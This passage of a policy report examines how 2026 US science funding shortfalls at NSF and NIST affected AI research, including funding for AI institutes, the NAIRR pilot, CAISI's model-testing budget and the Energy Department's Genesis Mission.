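NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its grants by September 21, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF ended the fiscal year nine days later with $1 billion unspent. *The New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), put the amount withheld from research at $1.4 billion, or about a fifth of the main research budget.

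Part of the difference between those figures may be money that left the research account. A White House budget office record, OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, lists $498 million in transfers to other accounts. NSF has until the end of September 2027 to commit the money that stayed in the research account.

The strongest evidence against the harsher accusation is the billion dollars that NSF had left unspent. If the agency had needed to cut its older programs to pay for unfunded legal duties, it would have run out of money.

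### The administration's part

The White House's fiscal 2026 request listed TIP as one of three "critical activities," along with AI and quantum information science, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it would have cut TIP by 43 percent from its 2024 level, to $350 million. It would also have cut biology, computing, engineering, and mathematical and physical sciences by 65 to 75 percent. The request for TIP was 9 percent of the amount the Act authorized, which suggests that the administration did not feel bound by the Act.

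In September 2026, NSF's acting head defended the new direction in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). He argued that science has changed, that industry and philanthropy play a growing role in research, and that NSF should manage its grants as a portfolio. He promised a renewed commitment to foundational research and said the plan was consistent with two White House policy documents. Lofgren replied the next day, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026), that NSF's leaders had no authority to make such changes without Congress. In the same press release, the committee's Democrats accused them of moving money from programs Congress had approved to "White House pet projects."

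Widder's argument fits 2023 best, when NSF used about half of a rare funding increase to build TIP, the directorate that Congress wanted, and left the older directorates to absorb inflation. For 2026, TIP's growth explains at most a third of the older directorates' losses, and that growth reflects a White House priority as well as the Act. Officials chose how to distribute the remaining losses, after Congress had told them to limit the cuts.

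## What did the shortfall mean for AI research?

NSF funds AI research at universities through ordinary grants and a network of AI research institutes. It also leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing power, data and models. NSF supports 78 percent of federally funded basic computer science research at universities, according to the Computing Research Association's *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024). NIST develops ways to measure AI systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests companies' models for weaknesses and national security risks.

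In 2024 NSF planned to spend less on AI than it had in 2021. After that, AI did better than most other fields, at least on paper. We can only estimate how much AI research lost because Congress did not fund the growth the Act called for.

### AI spending at NSF

The table gives NSF's own totals for AI spending across all its directorates, in millions of dollars. The 2021 figures are actual spending, and the rest are requests or plans.

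| Fiscal year | Type of figure | All NSF | Computing directorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Actual | 702 | 344 |
| 2023 | Request | 734 | 370 |
| 2024 | Plan | 636 | 342 |
| 2026 | Request | 655 | 285 |
| 2027 | Request | 655 | – |

NSF's 2024 plan for AI spending was 9 percent below what it actually spent in 2021 and $99 million below the 2023 request listed in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. NSF's total budget grew slightly between 2021 and 2024, so AI's share of it fell. The computing directorate's AI spending barely changed, and more than half of the decline was in mathematical and physical sciences.

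NSF's AI spending seems to have jumped in 2025. The House Science Committee's July 2026 background paper says that the $655 million requested for 2027 is less than NSF planned to spend in 2025, but doesn't give the 2025 amount. Granted AI, a website about grants, puts the cut to basic AI research at 32 percent. If that percentage refers to the same budget line, NSF planned to spend about $960 million on AI in 2025, roughly 50 percent more than in 2024. Some of the increase could be relabeling. NSF warns that its AI total may overlap with other topics, and researchers and officials had a reason to describe their work as AI once the White House had made AI a priority.

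The President's 2026 request favored AI over the rest of NSF's budget. It would have cut the agency's total funding by 57 percent but raised its AI spending by 3 percent from the 2024 level, increasing AI's share of the budget from 7 percent to 17 percent.

The request would have cut the computing directorate from $989 million in 2024 to $346 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, and NSF labeled $285 million of the remainder as AI. That would have left about $60 million for all other computing research, compared with almost $650 million in 2024. Even the directorate's AI spending would have fallen by 17 percent. AI spending would have risen in other sciences, from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in geosciences. This looks like a shift from research on AI itself toward using AI in other fields.

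Congress rejected that request, and the White House's estimates for 2026 show the computing directorate keeping roughly its 2024 budget. Even so, APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported in April 2026 that new awards were running low in every NSF directorate.

### Good proposals without money

In October 2022, two months after the Act became law, two members of the National Science Board wrote that NSF had been unable to fund 50 highly rated AI institutes, worth $1 billion, the year before. Dan Reed, then the board's chair, and Darío Gil, then IBM's research director, made the claim in *Insufficient NSF funding could doom the Chips and Science Act*, published in The Hill.

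The sum is plausible. It works out at $20 million per institute, about the same rate as the $100 million NSF later announced for five new and continuing institutes and their coordinating hub. But Reed and Gil were using the number to argue for full funding, and they don't say how highly reviewers had rated the proposals. NSF also turned the proposals down before the Act existed, so they are evidence of the demand the Act was meant to meet rather than of damage from the later shortfall.

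The institutes' funding fell after the Act passed. NSF requested $74.0 million for them in fiscal 2024, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. They received $52.3 million, which was 19 percent less than the year before and slightly less than in 2022. NSF's total budget fell by only 8 percent that year.

Other agencies also help pay for the institutes, and their contributions fell faster than NSF's. According to NITRD, total funding dropped from $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $69.0 million in 2024. The Agriculture Department's share fell by $32 million and NSF's by $12 million, so NSF's shortfall against the CHIPS and Science Act targets explains only part of the drop.

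In April 2021 Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, told a House hearing that the agency was "only funding 50 percent" of deserving proposals across all fields. AIP reported that the 2027 request would pay for 2,900 competitive awards, compared with 7,400 in fiscal 2025, and would cut the share of proposals funded from 18 to 7 percent.

The number of people NSF supports directly, from schoolteachers to senior researchers, would fall from more than 305,000 to about 94,000, according to the Ecological Society of America (2026). This is a forecast for a budget that appropriators in both chambers have opposed. It covers the whole agency, so AI proposals may fare better or worse than the average.

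### Shared computing

NAIRR has the widest gap between planned and actual funding of any AI program at the two agencies. The federal task force that designed it estimated in January 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. For fiscal 2026, the Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot and the House committee proposed $25 million. The final law provides $30 million, 7 percent of the task force's yearly average.

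ARI, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, welcomed that money as a sign that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI."

Congress never promised the $2.6 billion. A 2020 law on AI research created the task force, and the CHIPS and Science Act set no funding target for NAIRR. NSF could have used some of the funding growth planned in the Act to expand the pilot, but was not required to.

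Lawmakers agree on NAIRR's purpose. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write it into law. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, warned that as computing needs grow, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors" by large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

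### Testing AI models at NIST

NIST's AI budget is less than a tenth of NSF's. The fiscal 2026 law gives NIST at least $55 million for AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

AI is one of the few areas at NIST that would grow under the President's 2027 request. The AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, NIST would add 34 AI positions, and CAISI would get $27 million. Funding for quantum research would fall from $90 million to $62 million, and funding for biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its 2027 draft mentions AI as a reason to fund NIST but gives no amount for AI or CAISI.

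CAISI's workload has meanwhile grown. In May 2026 it agreed to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026).

The most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to expand the center. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that a limited version of the center, costing $26 million a year, could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or help intelligence agencies decide what to look for. Carrying out all of CAISI's tasks under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million.

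IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overhead. At that rate, $15 million pays for roughly 40 people and leaves nothing for computing or outside contracts. IFP based its staffing numbers on interviews with evaluation organizations and the size of comparable bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so $84 million is an informed guess. It is close to what Britain spends. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, which puts the British budget at about $80 million.

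Lawmakers have not settled on a figure either. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law. It would authorize $20 million a year, less than the President requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and said nobody yet knew the right number.

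CAISI's best-documented problems in 2026 had little to do with money. Its new director lost the job after four days in April, and his successor resigned in July after three months, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, CyberScoop reported. In his letter, Khanna also asked why the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

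In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. By November the center had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its appropriation did not change during these months, and a bigger one might not have kept a director in place or the reports public.

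The CHIPS and Science Act's shortfall is also a weak explanation for CAISI's small budget. NIST's laboratories did receive about $360 million less than their authorized level in 2026, more than four times IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. But Congress funded large earmarks in NIST's budget that year, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70 percent of the agency's main research account. Either Congress or NIST's leaders could have given CAISI more without increasing NIST's total, but they had other priorities.

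As a result, outsiders depend heavily on the companies for information about how safe their models are. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies pick. CAISI also tests models, so "entirely" is too strong, but its tests don't help outside researchers check a company's claims as long as it keeps the results private.

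### Was AI sheltered?

By fiscal 2026, AI research had mostly been spared compared with other fields. In the White House's estimates, computing avoided the large cuts that most of NSF's other older directorates took. NSF's AI spending probably rose in 2025, while the agency's total budget did not. The White House wants to fund more AI work at NIST while cutting most of the agency's other programs.

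AI research was not protected from the shortfall in fiscal 2024. NSF funding for the AI institutes fell by a larger percentage than the agency's overall budget, and NSF's planned AI spending was below its 2021 level. FedScoop pointed out at the time that the cuts to NSF and NIST came months after President Biden's executive order on AI gave both agencies major new tasks. AI got special treatment only after the administration changed, so little of the credit for it belongs to the Act.

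The protection may also be narrower than it appears, because AI research draws on other fields that NSF has cut, such as mathematics and social science. The 2027 request would close the social science directorate, whose research the Ecological Society of America describes as central to developing AI. The society is lobbying for NSF's budget, but studies of human behavior could plausibly help researchers judge how AI affects people.

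In 2024, about 7 percent of NSF's budget went to AI. If NSF had received its full authorization from fiscal 2023 to 2026 and kept that share constant, AI research would have had roughly $1.8 billion more over the four years. That would pay for about four years of NAIRR at the task force's estimated cost, or some 90 institutes at $20 million each.

The true figure could have been quite different. The Act reserved no money for AI. TIP, which was to grow fastest, spent about 12 percent of its 2024 budget on AI, so AI's share of NSF spending might have risen, but NSF might instead have spent the extra money on semiconductors and biotechnology. Universities would also have needed time to hire people and build facilities.

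Even so, $1.8 billion could have paid for useful work that AI companies, despite their heavy research spending, have little reason to do, such as training students who will work elsewhere, giving computing time to their critics, or publishing tests that make their products look bad. Obernolte's worry about closed doors is reasonable, but no one has directly measured how many students, projects or independent evaluations went unfunded because of the shortfall. The documented losses are smaller and more specific, such as the $12 million that NSF took out of the AI institutes in 2024.

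### What the Energy Department's money replaces

The federal government has started a large AI program outside NSF and NIST. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a platform to connect the country's supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI systems. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Gil, who once pleaded for NSF's AI institutes, now runs the mission as the department's under secretary for science.

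A law passed in July 2025 had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, five times NAIRR's 2026 budget. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and philanthropies and set up a shared computing service called the American Science Cloud. Scientists who want to use AI in physics, chemistry or energy research may be able to get some of what a full-size NAIRR would have offered from the department instead.

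In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the money is to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so not all of it adds to NSF's funding. The $5 billion may include grants that NSF would have made anyway. Kratsios also said at the hearing that total federal research funding would decline in 2027.

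The Genesis Mission also aims mainly to use AI to speed up other sciences. A university group that studies why models fail, or how to make them safer, would not be an obvious candidate for its money and would still depend largely on NSF's computing directorate. The White House says the $5 billion will go to research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities. That list doesn't include testing companies' models, so for now that work depends on CAISI's $10 million and whatever Congress gives CAISI for 2027.
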